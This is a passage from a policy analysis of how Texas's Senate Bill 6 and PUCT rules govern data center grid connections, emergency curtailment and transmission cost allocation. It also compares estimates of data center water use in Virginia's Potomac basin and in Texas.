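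To expose duplicate requests, the law makes developers disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change, delay or withdraw the current one. The utility may share this information only with the PUCT and ERCOT. The requirement covers only requests in Texas, so a company choosing between Dallas and northern Virginia does not have to disclose its Virginia request. The queue had reached 474 GW before the PUCT adopted the connection rule, so it is too early to say how many duplicates the requirement will remove.

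### What the PUCT dropped from the connection rule

DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the PUCT relaxed several of the terms it had proposed in March. The comparison below uses *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (a summary of the draft by the law firm Greenberg Traurig) and Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026).

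| Term | Draft of March 2026 | Rule adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Study fee | $100,000 up to 250 MW and $300,000 above that, plus any extra study costs | $100,000 |
| Nonrefundable connection fee | $50,000 per MW | None |
| Delay before a utility must report unused capacity | 6 months | 24 months |
| Security for capacity that goes unused | 20% goes back to the customer | The customer gets back everything left after unpaid bills |

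Dropping the connection fee saves the developer of a 1,000 MW campus $50 million. The longer delay may matter more to other developers, because a stalled project can now hold its capacity for two years before ERCOT hears of it, while their projects wait. Developers can fairly reply that some delays are outside their control, since a transformer can take more than two years to arrive.

### Cutting use in an emergency

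When supply runs short, ERCOT first calls on the reserves it buys in its markets. Once it has used nearly all of them, Senate Bill 6 lets it tell utilities to make large customers either run their backup generators or cut their use. A 200 MW data center with 200 MW of generators could keep computing and free 200 MW for other customers. The law does not waive emissions limits, so a data center whose permit did not allow it to run its generators would have to cut its use instead.

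This power applies only to customers whose backup generators can cover at least half of their demand. It exempts data centers that connected before the law, unless they expand. If the shortage gets worse and ERCOT orders blackouts, utilities must be able to cut off customers that connected directly to transmission lines after 2025, apart from critical industrial and natural gas sites.

When ERCOT calculates prices, it has to treat an order for data centers to use backup power like a blackout. Otherwise the drop in demand would make the shortage look milder and lower the price just when power plants are most needed.

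The law also requires ERCOT to create a service that pays customers of at least 75 MW to cut their use, with at least 24 hours' notice, when ERCOT expects an emergency. Customers that already cut their use when prices are high cannot take part. This avoids paying them for cuts they would make anyway, but it excludes the customers with the most practice, such as many cryptocurrency mines. *Now What?*, a review by the law firm Lloyd Gosselink, lists the service as a separate rulemaking.

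Texas avoids the conflict over state authority that led FERC to reject PJM's plan for early cuts, because the state's own legislature ordered these.

A brief drop in voltage can make many data centers switch to backup power at once, and the sudden loss of demand can force power plants offline. On 9 July 2026 the PUCT unanimously adopted standards meant to prevent such cascading outages, despite objections from data center and industrial groups, according to *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026). The PUCT has since asked lawmakers to clarify its authority to impose reliability requirements directly on data centers, without going through utilities, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas PUC Responds to Abbott on Data Centers*.

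### Deals with existing power plants

A data center can get power quickly by locating beside an existing power plant and buying its output directly, but this leaves less for everyone else. If a 500 MW gas plant starts sending 400 MW to a data center next door, the rest of the grid loses 400 MW of supply.

Under Senate Bill 6, the plant's owner must first notify ERCOT, which has 120 days to study the deal. The PUCT then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or impose conditions. If the PUCT misses that deadline, the deal goes ahead.

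If the plant can run on demand, the conditions must require it to offer ERCOT as much capacity as it did before the deal whenever ERCOT expects an emergency. In the example, the data center would have to give up its 400 MW and run on backup power or shut down. The PUCT can also require that other customers not pay for transmission lines that the deal leaves underused.

These terms protect supply in an emergency better than they protect prices. On an ordinary afternoon, the gas plant's 400 MW would still be missing from the market, and a more expensive plant might set the price for everyone. The review covers only stand-alone plants registered by 1 September 2025, and it exempts a plant if the data center's parent company already owned most of it in January 2025. Consumer groups can't take part, because the law limits the proceedings to the PUCT, ERCOT, the local utility and the parties to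 the deal.

The PUCT approved the first such deal in July 2026, for an AI data center beside a wind farm. Wilden (2026) reports in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* that the data center must cut its power use quickly in grid emergencies and faces limits on joining programs that pay customers to cut their use. The law firm White & Case notes that the emergency cut can exceed the capacity of the neighboring plant. For example, ERCOT could require a 300 MW data center beside a 200 MW wind farm to cut all 300 MW. A full cut makes sense on a windless evening, because the data center would otherwise take all its power from the grid.

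### How four short intervals decide who pays

ERCOT's wires companies share the cost of high-voltage lines across the grid, so a customer in Houston helps pay for a line in West Texas. Each local distribution company pays according to its customers' demand in four 15-minute intervals a year, one at each month's grid-wide peak from June through September. This method is known as four coincident peaks, or 4CP (The Cannon Online, 2026).

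The companies then pass their shares on to customers. In January 2026, a large customer connected to Oncor's transmission lines paid a rate of $68,550 per MW per year, according to Retail Electric Providers for Affordable Innovative Rates, a coalition of electricity retailers. Households pay by the kilowatt-hour, regardless of when they use the electricity.

Suppose two customers each normally draw 100 MW. One draws 100 MW in all four intervals and pays $6.86 million for the year. The other cuts its use to 10 MW in those intervals and pays $0.69 million, although it uses the same lines during almost all other hours. If it misjudged one of the four peaks and drew its usual 100 MW, its average across the four intervals would rise to 32.5 MW and its charge to $2.23 million.

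Nobody knows for certain which intervals will count until the month is over, so the second customer has to cut its use more than four times. If it did so for three hours on each of 20 hot afternoons, it would give up 5,400 MWh, or 0.6% of the electricity it could use in a year. It would save $6.17 million, or about $1,140 for each megawatt-hour given up. A cryptocurrency miner would gladly stop for that much. An AI data center's operator might not want to interrupt its work, but could run its own generators where its permits allow.

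Other customers make up the difference. If the wires companies bill for 85,000 MW at this rate, they collect about $5.8 billion. If large customers accounting for 5,000 MW then avoid the peaks, the companies still need $5.8 billion, so the rate for everyone else rises by about 6%.

The argument for this method is that the grid has to carry the highest summer demand, so customers who stay off it at those times let wires companies build less. NRG, which owns electricity retailers and power plants in Texas, told the PUCT in comments that the method does not reduce future spending on transmission. NRG also has a commercial interest, since households that buy from its retailers pay what large customers avoid. PUCT staff broadly agreed with the critics. Their draft report, summarized in K&L Gates' *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026), found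 that some large industrial customers reduce their charges without equally reducing the costs they cause. It also found that the method misses winter shortages and that the 15-minute measurement period is probably too short.

The critics are right about lines that carry power in every season, because a new line to a data center costs the same whether or not the data center switches off for an hour in August. The case for rewarding data centers for cutting their power use is stronger where a line is full only on the hottest afternoons.

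The retailers' coalition objects to charging retailers by the kilowatt-hour instead of by peak demand. A large customer saves $68,550 a year by cutting one megawatt at the four peaks, but a retailer whose household customers make the same cut saves only about $94, because a short cut removes few kilowatt-hours. San Antonio's city-owned utility, CPS Energy, has signed up more than 180,000 customers for programs that can cut demand by 184 MW. At Oncor's rate, cutting that much at all four peaks would be worth about $12.6 million a year. Charging retailers by peak demand could encourage similar programs elsewhere, though households without flexible appliances or batteries might pay more.

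### The proposal to replace the four peaks

Senate Bill 6 requires the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) to amend its transmission charges by 31 December 2026. The PUCT's *Proposal for Publication* (2026), considered on 9 July, would base those charges on the highest-demand 30-minute interval in each month and create separate tariffs for large customers.

Under those tariffs, a large customer would tell the utility how much power it wants before connecting, and that figure would set a minimum for its bills. Masum (2026) reports in *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* that the charges would start as soon as the power was available, even if the data center was not ready to use it, and would run for at least 20 years. PUCT staff had earlier suggested 10 to 15 years, and Dominion's new contracts in Virginia run for 14 years.

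The table applies the proposal to the same two customers, with the rate held at $68,550 per MW. The last row assumes the minimum equals the full 100 MW.

| Method | Customer that never cuts | Customer that cuts to 10 MW at the four summer peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Four summer peaks | $6.86 million | $0.69 million |
| Twelve monthly peaks | $6.86 million | $4.80 million |
| Minimum charge on 100 MW | $6.86 million | $6.86 million |

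A customer could still try to avoid all 12 peaks, but that would be harder in spring and fall, when the monthly peak could fall on almost any unusually warm or cold day. NRG suggested stronger versions, including one that would measure demand over four consecutive hours each month and another that would count a peak hour every day of the year. Lloyd Gosselink found that many commenters wanted to change the current method but disagreed about its replacement.

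The minimum charge would do more than the switch to 12 peaks to stop new data centers from avoiding costs. At the current rate, it would also bring in about $1.37 million per MW over 20 years, far more than the connection fee that the PUCT dropped. That fee was a single payment of $50,000 per MW, less than nine months of transmission charges.

The minimum charge would also limit the harm from the 24-month delay in reporting unused capacity. A developer that held 100 MW for two years after the power was ready would owe about $13.7 million. If the PUCT weakens the charge before adopting it, holding unused capacity will be cheap.

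The two rules are harder to reconcile on security deposits. Under the July proposal, if a developer withdrew, the utility would deduct its spending from the deposit, return one-fifth of the remainder and use the rest to hold down transmission rates. The September rule returns the whole balance when capacity goes unused. Unless the provisions end up covering different deposits or situations, the PUCT will have to choose between them.

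Governor Abbott has presented these changes as his own effort to protect households. On 10 June 2026 he told the PUCT to make data centers pay the full cost of the infrastructure they need, and to begin reducing households' transmission costs by 31 July. In July, the Office of the Texas Governor promised in *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026) that households would not pay for the industry's growth. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that most of the policies had begun before his directive, in response to state law. The most important policy for household bills was still a proposal.

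### The new high-voltage lines

Transmission charges are likely to rise because Texas is planning its first 765-kilovolt lines, which can carry far more power than the 345-kilovolt lines it uses now. Three would serve the Permian Basin, the oil region of West Texas, under a plan the PUCT approved in September 2024. The plan would cost about $14 billion, including local upgrades, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank. Two more 765-kilovolt lines would connect the north and south of the ERCOT grid.

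Only part of the $14 billion should be attributed to data centers. The foundation attributes the growth expected in West Texas to oil and gas companies switching their equipment to electricity, to data centers and to other industry. The PUCT ordered the plan in December 2023, well before the connection queue began growing fastest. The same lines would serve all these customers, so any split of the cost between oil and data centers would depend on whose demand the planners counted first.

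Texas Public Policy Foundation's *An Economic Assessment of the 765-kV Strategic Transmission Expansion Plan* argues that ERCOT and the PUCT never examined whether power plants close to demand could do the same job as the 765-kV lines more cheaply. It favors a "generation-first framework", with plants that can run on demand. That comparison is reasonable to ask for, particularly since wires companies such as Oncor earn a regulated return on what they build. But a gas plant near a city would not bring more power to the Permian Basin. It would also take about as long to build as a major line, and in ERCOT's market nobody can order an investor to build it.

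### What the lines could add to a household bill

Novaknown notes that the PUCT's September rule includes no estimate of its effect on household bills. A rough calculation shows what determines the effect of new lines on those bills. Suppose the Permian plan costs customers $1.4 billion a year in returns, depreciation and upkeep, or 10% of its $14 billion price. As in the earlier example, the grid already collects $5.8 billion on 85,000 MW, and a household draws 4 kW at the peaks.

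| New demand that pays at the peaks | Annual charge per MW | Change in the household's monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| None | $85,000 | +$5.50 |
| 10 GW | $76,100 | +$2.50 |
| 20 GW | $68,800 | +$0.10 |

The plan would cost the household almost nothing if about 20 GW of new demand helped pay for it. BloombergNEF's 22% share could imply 19 GW of steady data center load in ERCOT in 2035, and oil and gas companies would add some demand too. But if the data centers connected and then avoided drawing grid power during the peaks, the household would pay the same as it would without them.

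The actual increase could easily be larger, because the calculation leaves out the two north-south lines and everything else the wires companies plan to build. It also covers only transmission, not the price of electricity.

### Who pays for upgrades farther away

Under the July proposal, a data center would pay cash for the wires and substation work needed to connect its site, and the utility could not charge those costs to anyone else. Masum points out that the proposal leaves open who would pay when ERCOT finds that a project also requires work on the wider grid. Virginia's regulator has not decided that question either.

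A 500 MW data center might need $30 million of equipment at its site and $400 million of upgrades to lines 60 miles away. It would pay for the equipment directly. If the cost of the upgrades went into the shared pool, customers would pay about $40 million a year for them at the same 10%, while the data center would pay about $34 million a year in transmission charges. Other customers would cover the remaining $6 million, and the data center would contribute nothing toward the rest of the grid.

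If the upgrades cost $200 million, the data center would pay $14 million a year more than their annual cost, and everyone else's charges would fall slightly. At these rates, the break-even point is about $690,000 of shared upgrades per megawatt of new demand. Data centers could therefore lower household bills, as Abbott promised, if they connect near lines with spare capacity, but they might not if they are built at remote sites that need long new lines.

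Charging each data center for all the upgrades it requires would protect households better, but developers could object that later customers would use the same lines without paying for them. Reimbursements from those customers to the data center would partly solve this. Texas Policy Research, a free-market think tank, supports making new customers pay for the infrastructure they need, but warns against rules for data centers alone because lawmakers could later apply them to other industries. A charge based on connection size would meet that objection because it would treat steel mills and data centers alike.

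## Water use by data centers in Virginia and Texas

BloombergNEF's public summary of its forecast gives no water figures, so estimates of how data center growth will affect water supplies have to come from other research. Most of that research relies on models, because few operators report their water use. Data centers probably account for less than 1% of the water used in Texas, and for about 1% of the water that utilities supply around Washington. The strain is greater on particular rivers, aquifers and water utilities, especially in hot, dry summers.

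### Water at the data center and at the power plant

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. *Water Use Requirements for Data Centers in Texas*, a paper from the University of Texas research group COMPASS, divides cooling into two loops. An inner loop of air or liquid carries heat away from the chips, and an outer loop releases it outdoors. Data centers use most of their water in the outer loop, where many have cooling towers that evaporate it. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.68 kWh of heat, so a site that relied entirely on evaporation would lose about 1.5 liters for every kWh it used. Salts build up in the remaining water, so operators regularly replace some of it with fresh water.

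The power plants that supply data centers also use water. In Texas, gas plants consume 0.2 to 1.1 gallons per kWh, coal plants 0.5 to 1 gallon, and nuclear plants 0.5 to 0.6 gallons, according to COMPASS. Wind and solar farms consume almost none. A data center that needs no water for cooling can still increase water use elsewhere in the state.

Withdrawal is all the water a power plant takes from a source, and consumption is the part it doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Texas power plants withdraw an average of 87 gallons per kWh but consume only 0.96, because some plants on the Gulf Coast pump seawater through once and return it to the sea.

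### What a 100 MW data center would use

A 100 MW data center at 70% utilization uses about 613 million kWh a year. In *Thirsty Data*, a set of slides from the nonprofit Houston Advanced Research Center, Cook and Kinney (2026) cite an average of about 95 gallons of water per MWh for cooling, or 0.36 liters per kWh. At that rate, cooling would use about 221 million liters (58 million gallons) a year, or 160,000 gallons a day, as much as 530 households using 300 gallons each.

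Amazon reports a much lower average for its own data centers, 0.12 liters per kWh in 2025 (Bader, *Amazon Data Centers Now Use Less Water*). At that rate, the same site would use about 74 million liters (19 million gallons) a year, or 53,000 gallons a day.

Both figures are averages across sites with different kinds of cooling. For a site that relies on cooling towers, COMPASS gives 0.46 to 0.66 gallons per kWh. At the middle of that range, about 2.1 liters, the site would use roughly 340 million gallons a year, nearly six times as much as at the 0.36-liter rate. (These results may be slightly too high, because companies often calculate the rate using only the electricity that goes to the computers.)

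### Saving water usually takes more electricity

Dry cooling releases heat into the air through something like a car radiator, with almost no evaporation. It works less well in hot weather, so fans and refrigeration equipment use more electricity. Engineers measure the extra electricity with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use.

The table compares four ways of cooling 60 MW of computers running steadily all year. It uses the midpoint of each COMPASS range and assumes that any electricity beyond what the cooling-tower site needs comes from a gas plant that consumes 0.86 gallons of water per kWh.

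| Cooling method | PUE | Electricity per year | Water at the site | Extra water at the gas plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | 1.23 | 644 GWh | 294 million gallons | None |
| Hybrid of heat pump and evaporation | 1.25 | 657 GWh | 139 million gallons | 11 million gallons |
| Heat pump | 1.45 | 762 GWh | 55 million gallons | 102 million gallons |
| Dry cooling | 1.75 | 920 GWh | 3 million gallons | 237 million gallons |

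Dry cooling almost eliminates water use at the site, but in this example it reduces total water consumption by only about a fifth. If the extra electricity it needs came from wind or solar farms, it would save nearly all the water. The hybrid system uses much less water than a cooling tower and hardly any more electricity, but COMPASS estimates that it costs about three times as much to build.

Dry cooling also adds an average of 31 MW to the site's power demand, and more on hot afternoons, when the ERCOT grid sets its demand records. A town short of water might reasonably prefer dry cooling, while a grid operator short of power would prefer a cooling tower.

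Newer chip cooling makes this conflict less severe. Liquid that flows directly over the chips, or through plates attached to them, removes heat so efficiently that the outer loop can often work without evaporation. Developers often call such systems "closed-loop", but the term can mislead because it may describe only the inner loop. *Thirsty Data* (Cook, 2025) estimates water use for the 1.2 GW Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which has a closed loop of liquid at its chips. The campus would use 4.9 to 7.6 billion gallons a year with water-cooled chillers outdoors, or 0.6 to 1.3 billion with hybrid chillers. These figures are calculations for possible designs, but they show that a closed loop at the chips does not guarantee low water use.

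### Northern Virginia's data centers and the Potomac

Loudoun County built a separate network in 2010 to supply treated wastewater for irrigation and industrial cooling. Loudoun Water, the local utility, delivered more than 750 million gallons of this reclaimed water in 2025, up from 736 million in 2024, according to its *Reclaimed Water Program*. Data centers take about 90% of it. They also used roughly 950 million gallons of drinking water in a recent year, which brings their total to about 1.6 billion gallons a year, or 4.4 million gallons a day.

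Reclaimed water deliveries grew by about 2% in 2025. Unless the network expands faster, new data centers with evaporative cooling will depend mostly on drinking water. Stafford County, farther south, is planning a system that could supply new data centers with up to 6 million gallons of reclaimed water on a peak day, according to Jacobs' *Advancing a reclaimed water supply for data centers in Virginia*.

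Water use varies widely among data centers. JLARC found that 83% of Virginia's data centers use no more water than a large office building, a figure quoted prominently in *Data Centers and Water Use*, an industry handout from the Data Center Coalition. Because this figure counts data centers rather than gallons, the other 17% could still use most of the water. If 83 sites used 5 million gallons a year each and another 17 used 50 million each, the 17 would account for two-thirds of the total. JLARC also concluded that data centers' water use was sustainable but growing and could be better managed, according to VACo's *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy*, though the industry handout mentions only that it was sustainable.

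The best measurements cover the Potomac basin. The Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin (ICPRB) used utilities' records for Loudoun and Prince William counties and estimated the rest from data centers' power demand. ICPRB's *Data Centers and Water Use in the Potomac River Basin* (2026) estimates that data centers in the Washington area consumed about 4 million gallons of water a day in 2025. The area's water system supplies an average of 400 million gallons a day and about 600 million at its August peak, according to *Water Impacts of Data Centers in the Potomac River Basin* (2025), a summary of a talk by the commission's Alimatou Seck.

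| Data centers' share in 2025 | Washington area | Whole Potomac basin |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals | 1% | 0.3% |
| Consumption over the year | 9% | 3% |
| Consumption in summer | Up to 12% | Not given |

Data centers' share of water consumption is much larger than their share of withdrawals because about 75% of the water they use does not return to the river, while households return most of the water they use indoors through the sewers. Cooling with reclaimed water saves drinking water but can still reduce the river's flow, because cooling towers evaporate treated wastewater that might otherwise have flowed back to it.

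### Summer demand and drought

About 40% of the data centers in the Potomac basin use only air cooling, and many others need little water in winter, when cold air provides most of the cooling. In summer, their monthly use can be almost three times the annual average, and daily use can reach ten times the average. Across the Washington area, data centers' consumption rises to about 15 million gallons on the peak day. The peak comes when people are watering their gardens and the Potomac is at its lowest.

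Water utilities, like power companies, have to build enough capacity for the day of highest demand. At the basin's average of 800 gallons a day per megawatt, a 100 MW data center would use 80,000 gallons a day. With evaporative cooling, it could use 850,000 gallons on the hottest day. Six such sites could need 5 million gallons a day of treatment capacity but use only a tenth of it on average. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) reports that large data centers with evaporative cooling often need more than 1 million gallons on a peak summer day, and that some planned sites may need as much as 8 million.

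ICPRB projects that data centers in the Washington area will consume about 22 million gallons a day by 2050 and more than 80 million on the peak day. That peak equals about 13% of the area's total August peak today. Data centers upstream of the drinking water intakes would consume another 5 million gallons a day on average and 17 million at peak, up from almost nothing now. Upstream consumption is more serious in a drought because that water never reaches the intakes. The Potomac provides three-quarters of the supply for utilities serving 5 million people and is the only source of drinking water for Washington, D.C., and Arlington County.

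These projections depend on PJM's long-range forecast that demand in Dominion's zone will rise 135% by 2050, so they share its uncertainty. At current rates of water use, 22 million gallons a day would correspond to roughly 30 to 37 GW of data centers. Dominion expects only 16.6 GW among its customers by 2046. The projection therefore requires a lot of growth in the cooperatives' territories, cooling that uses more water per megawatt, or both. ICPRB thinks large new sites may rely more on water, though better technology could reduce their needs.

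Data centers in the basin mostly buy water from public utilities, so existing limits on large consumers during low river flows don't apply to them. ICPRB recommends closing this gap. Loudoun Water favors more storage, and argues in *Data Centers and Impacts of Water Supply* that reclaimed water and storage in old quarries have kept it ahead of demand. A utility can fill a quarry in winter and draw on it during a drought, but more storage would not reduce data centers' total consumption.

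### Eastern Virginia's groundwater

Supplies are tighter in Virginia's coastal plain, where homes and industry draw on a large aquifer. A state study found that a data center with evaporative cooling was unlikely to get a reliable and sufficient supply of groundwater anywhere in the region, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Study on Data Centers Calls for Tighter Water Regulations* (2026). Any other new industry that needed as much water would have the same problem.

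The study does not attribute the aquifer's condition to data centers. Water levels rose after a paper mill closed about 15 years ago, but the recovery has stalled, and researchers expect levels to fall as the population grows and industry uses more water. Most of the state's existing and planned data center capacity is in areas where public utilities supply mainly river and reservoir water. But there are no comprehensive public data on how much groundwater data centers withdraw, so their effect on the aquifer is unknown.

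### Why the Texas estimates differ

Published estimates of data center water use in Texas in 2030 range from 29 billion to 399 billion gallons. Several come from HARC, the Houston center where Cook and Kinney work. Texas Scorecard reported the highest, from a draft of HARC's white paper. Two months after Cook's slides, HARC's *Texas Data Center Boom Could Consume Up to 161 Billion Gallons* (2026) halved the estimate for 2025.

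| Estimate | Year | Data center capacity assumed | Water use, including power plants | Share of state water use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, November 2025 | 2025 | 9.6 GW | 49 billion gallons | 0.8% |
| HARC, January 2026 | 2025 | Not given | 25 billion gallons | About 0.4% |
| COMPASS | 2025 | 8 GW | 43.5 billion gallons | 0.75% |
| HARC, January 2026 | 2030 | Up to 78 GW | 29 to 161 billion gallons | 0.5% to 2.7% |
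| COMPASS, average of scenarios | 2030 | 40 to 70 GW | 224 billion gallons | 3.7% |
| COMPASS, average of scenarios | 2040 | 60 to 110 GW | 346 billion gallons | 5.8% |

The 78 GW is the upper capacity figure in Cook's slides, which give the same range of water use for 2030. UT Jackson School of Geosciences' *Data Centers Are Growing in Texas, But Big Questions Remain* (2026) gives COMPASS's 2040 results as a range of 3% to 9%. Manufacturing uses about 7% of Texas's water today.

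These forecasts depend most on assumed capacity, which is very high. BloombergNEF expects the United States to have 118 GW of data centers in 2030, so 78 GW in Texas would be two-thirds of the national total. Even the middle of COMPASS's range, 55 GW, would be almost half. COMPASS also cites ERCOT's forecast of more than 70 GW by 2030, which comes from a series that includes many projects developers may never build.

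Cooling assumptions explain much of the remaining difference. COMPASS's 2030 scenarios have less capacity than HARC's upper case, but about twice as much water use per gigawatt. In COMPASS's middle case for cooling, data centers use 0.25 gallons per kWh of computing, compared with an average of 0.095 gallons per kWh in HARC's slides.

A lower cooling rate may also explain why HARC reduced its estimate for 2025. Cook's estimate of 49 billion gallons included 34 billion for cooling and 15 billion at power plants. But if 9.6 GW of data centers ran at full power all year and used 95 gallons per MWh, they would need about 8 billion gallons for cooling. Adding the same 15 billion gives 23 billion, close to the revised 25 billion. The lower figure is more plausible because Bluefield Research, which the Data Center Coalition cites, estimates that all US data centers used about 39 billion gallons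 in 2025. If that covers cooling alone, the earlier 34 billion gallons for cooling in Texas would be 87% of the national total.

Both HARC and COMPASS count water used at power plants, which makes up less than a third of Cook's 49 billion gallons but about 60% of the total in COMPASS's scenarios for 2030. The mix of power plants can change COMPASS's 2040 total by more than 180 billion gallons with the same data center capacity. Cook and Kinney found a similar effect in New Mexico, where replacing old power plants would reduce the indirect water use of planned data centers from 16.5 billion to 2.9 billion gallons a year.

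Counting the water that power plants use to generate electricity for data centers makes sense when estimating all the water use that data centers cause. It is less useful to a city deciding whether it can supply a data center with water. It can also lead to double counting, because Texas's water plan already has a category for steam power plants, which account for about 5% of demand. Axios' *Texas power plants use more water than data centers* (2026) reports a Sierra Club analysis showing that the state's gas and coal plants consumed more water than its data centers did in 2024. The plants used some of that water to generate electricity for data centers.

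### What BloombergNEF's forecast could mean for Texas

If data centers take 22% of ERCOT's electricity in 2035, they could use about 164 TWh a year. At 95 gallons per MWh, cooling would take about 16 billion gallons of water, or 0.3% of the state's projected use. COMPASS's scenarios for 2030 imply about 560 gallons per MWh for cooling and power plants together, which would bring the total to about 91 billion gallons, or 1.5%. That is below COMPASS's 3% to 9%, mainly because BloombergNEF forecasts far fewer data centers in Texas.

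On-site gas plants could raise or lower the result. Simple gas turbines need little cooling water, while plants that also drive a steam turbine usually need more. Margaret Cook told Capacity, a trade publication, that for its 2.7% figure HARC assumed mostly plants with steam turbines, along with cooling that uses an average amount of water. Cook also said risk should not be judged from the statewide figure, because "the impacts are really local."

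COMPASS's maps show several planned AI campuses in West and Central Texas, where the state expects water shortages by 2040, while East Texas has a surplus. A campus using 1 billion gallons a year would account for less than 0.02% of the state's water use, but it would increase demand by a fifth in a town that uses 5 billion gallons.

Some of these campuses could use the salty water that oil and gas wells bring up in the Permian Basin, which amounts to more than 20 million barrels, or about 840 million gallons, a day. About a fifth of it, roughly 61 billion gallons a year before treatment losses, is dilute enough for the cheaper kind of desalination. That is more than any of the estimates of what Texas data centers use now. But treatment takes electricity and leaves concentrated brine, and COMPASS finds that desalinating slightly salty groundwater is cheaper.

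### A state water plan without data centers

Texas adopted the Texas Water Development Board's *2027 State Water Plan* (2026) on 23 July 2026 without a forecast for data centers, according to Webb's *Texas green-lights water plan lacking data center forecasts* (2026). The plan guides what cities and regions build to prepare for drought. Most of its data are from 2020, according to E&E News' *Texas water plan ignores data center surge*. The next plan, due in 2032, will probably use figures from 2026 and 2027, so it could miss many of the data centers that open between 2028 and 2032.

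Texas's water plan projects total demand of 17.4 million acre-feet in 2030, or about 5.7 trillion gallons, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas Water Plan Shows $174B Price Tag and Growing Supply Gap*. Its figures imply a potential shortage of about 3.6 million acre-feet in a drought that year. HARC's upper estimate for data centers is 494,000 acre-feet. If all of that were new demand, it would increase the shortage by about 14%. The actual increase should be smaller, since HARC's estimate includes existing data centers and power plants and assumes a very large build-out.

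### Disclosure rules and local limits

Texas requires data centers to answer the Water Development Board's annual water survey, but fewer than 30% did last year. In September 2026 Governor Abbott ordered the board to penalize those that don't respond (Martinez and Ford, 2026, *Texas could penalize data centers for not reporting water use*). The board may struggle to enforce this because the state has no complete list of operators' addresses. Officials told senators they could not tell whether companies were ignoring the surveys or had never received them (Inside Climate News, *There’s No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*).

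A separate PUCT survey about water sources, cooling systems and electricity demand also had a poor response. Only 28 companies replied, about 92 facilities, according to Martinez (2026), in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*. Texas has 341 data centers, according to Hunt (2026), in *Texas asked data centers to report their water use*. The 92 include some still in development, so the survey covers less than 27% of the state's operating data centers.

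Companies have been just as reluctant to let ERCOT publish details of their projects. By 3 December 2026, they had agreed to let it disclose water use, electricity demand and noise levels for only six of more than 400 projects (Foxhall, 2026, *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details*). The governor's audit requires developers to give the state information about water use, but the public may never see it. Some companies treat even the type of cooling system as a trade secret, The Dallas Express reports.

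Texas lawmakers may impose stricter rules in 2027. Abbott has recommended that they require data centers to use the most efficient systems for recirculating water. In November, Senator Charles Perry filed a bill to protect water supplies and communities from the effects of data centers, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation to Protect Texas Water Resources and Communities* (2026). Corning's *Texas lawmakers are still trying to figure out how much water* (2026) reports that Fort Worth's zoning commission considered local rules for data centers in July.

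Virginia officials have mostly issued recommendations. Prince William County's *Recommendations on Water and Energy Use by Data Centers* (2025) builds on an earlier county policy of encouraging efficient water use in a large area planned for data centers. The state's groundwater study goes further, recommending giving regulators more power to refuse permits for industrial withdrawals and requiring large applicants to consider river or reclaimed water first. These changes need action by the legislature, but the state withheld the study for more than six months. The governor's office released it in August 2026, after the Associated Press asked about the delay, and blamed a backlog from the previous administration.

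### Do newer data centers need less water?

The industry argues that newer designs have largely solved the problem of water use. Developers told Texas lawmakers that closed-loop cooling greatly reduces it, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Data Center Developers Play Offense on Water*. Google has promised to use air-cooled, closed-loop systems in all its new data centers. The Data Center Coalition compares the industry's 39 billion gallons a year with 533 billion for food and beverage companies and 2.5 trillion that leak from water utilities' pipes. These comparisons are useful nationally, but they don't show the effect on a town whose largest new water customer is a data center.

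The Potomac records are the best independent support for the industry's argument. The average of 800 gallons a day per megawatt equals 0.13 to 0.18 liters per kWh, depending on how much of their rated power the data centers draw. That is close to the 0.12 liters per kWh that Amazon reports and less than half the average in HARC's slides. Data centers can also operate in the basin without evaporating water, as the 40% of sites there that use only air cooling do.

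This evidence applies less well to Texas, where longer, hotter summers make dry cooling harder. The Water Development Board told The Dallas Express that it cannot determine how much water closed-loop systems use because it does not collect data on cooling systems. Developers may be right about their new designs, but Texas has no public measurements to confirm it.

Amazon roughly halved its water use per kWh, from 0.25 liters in 2021 to 0.12 in 2025. The company says its current rate is about one-seventh of the industry average, which implies an average of roughly 0.84 liters. Amazon's rate is about a third of the 0.36 liters in HARC's slides. Total water use can still rise when the rate falls, since a company that halves its water use per kWh while tripling its electricity use needs 50% more water.
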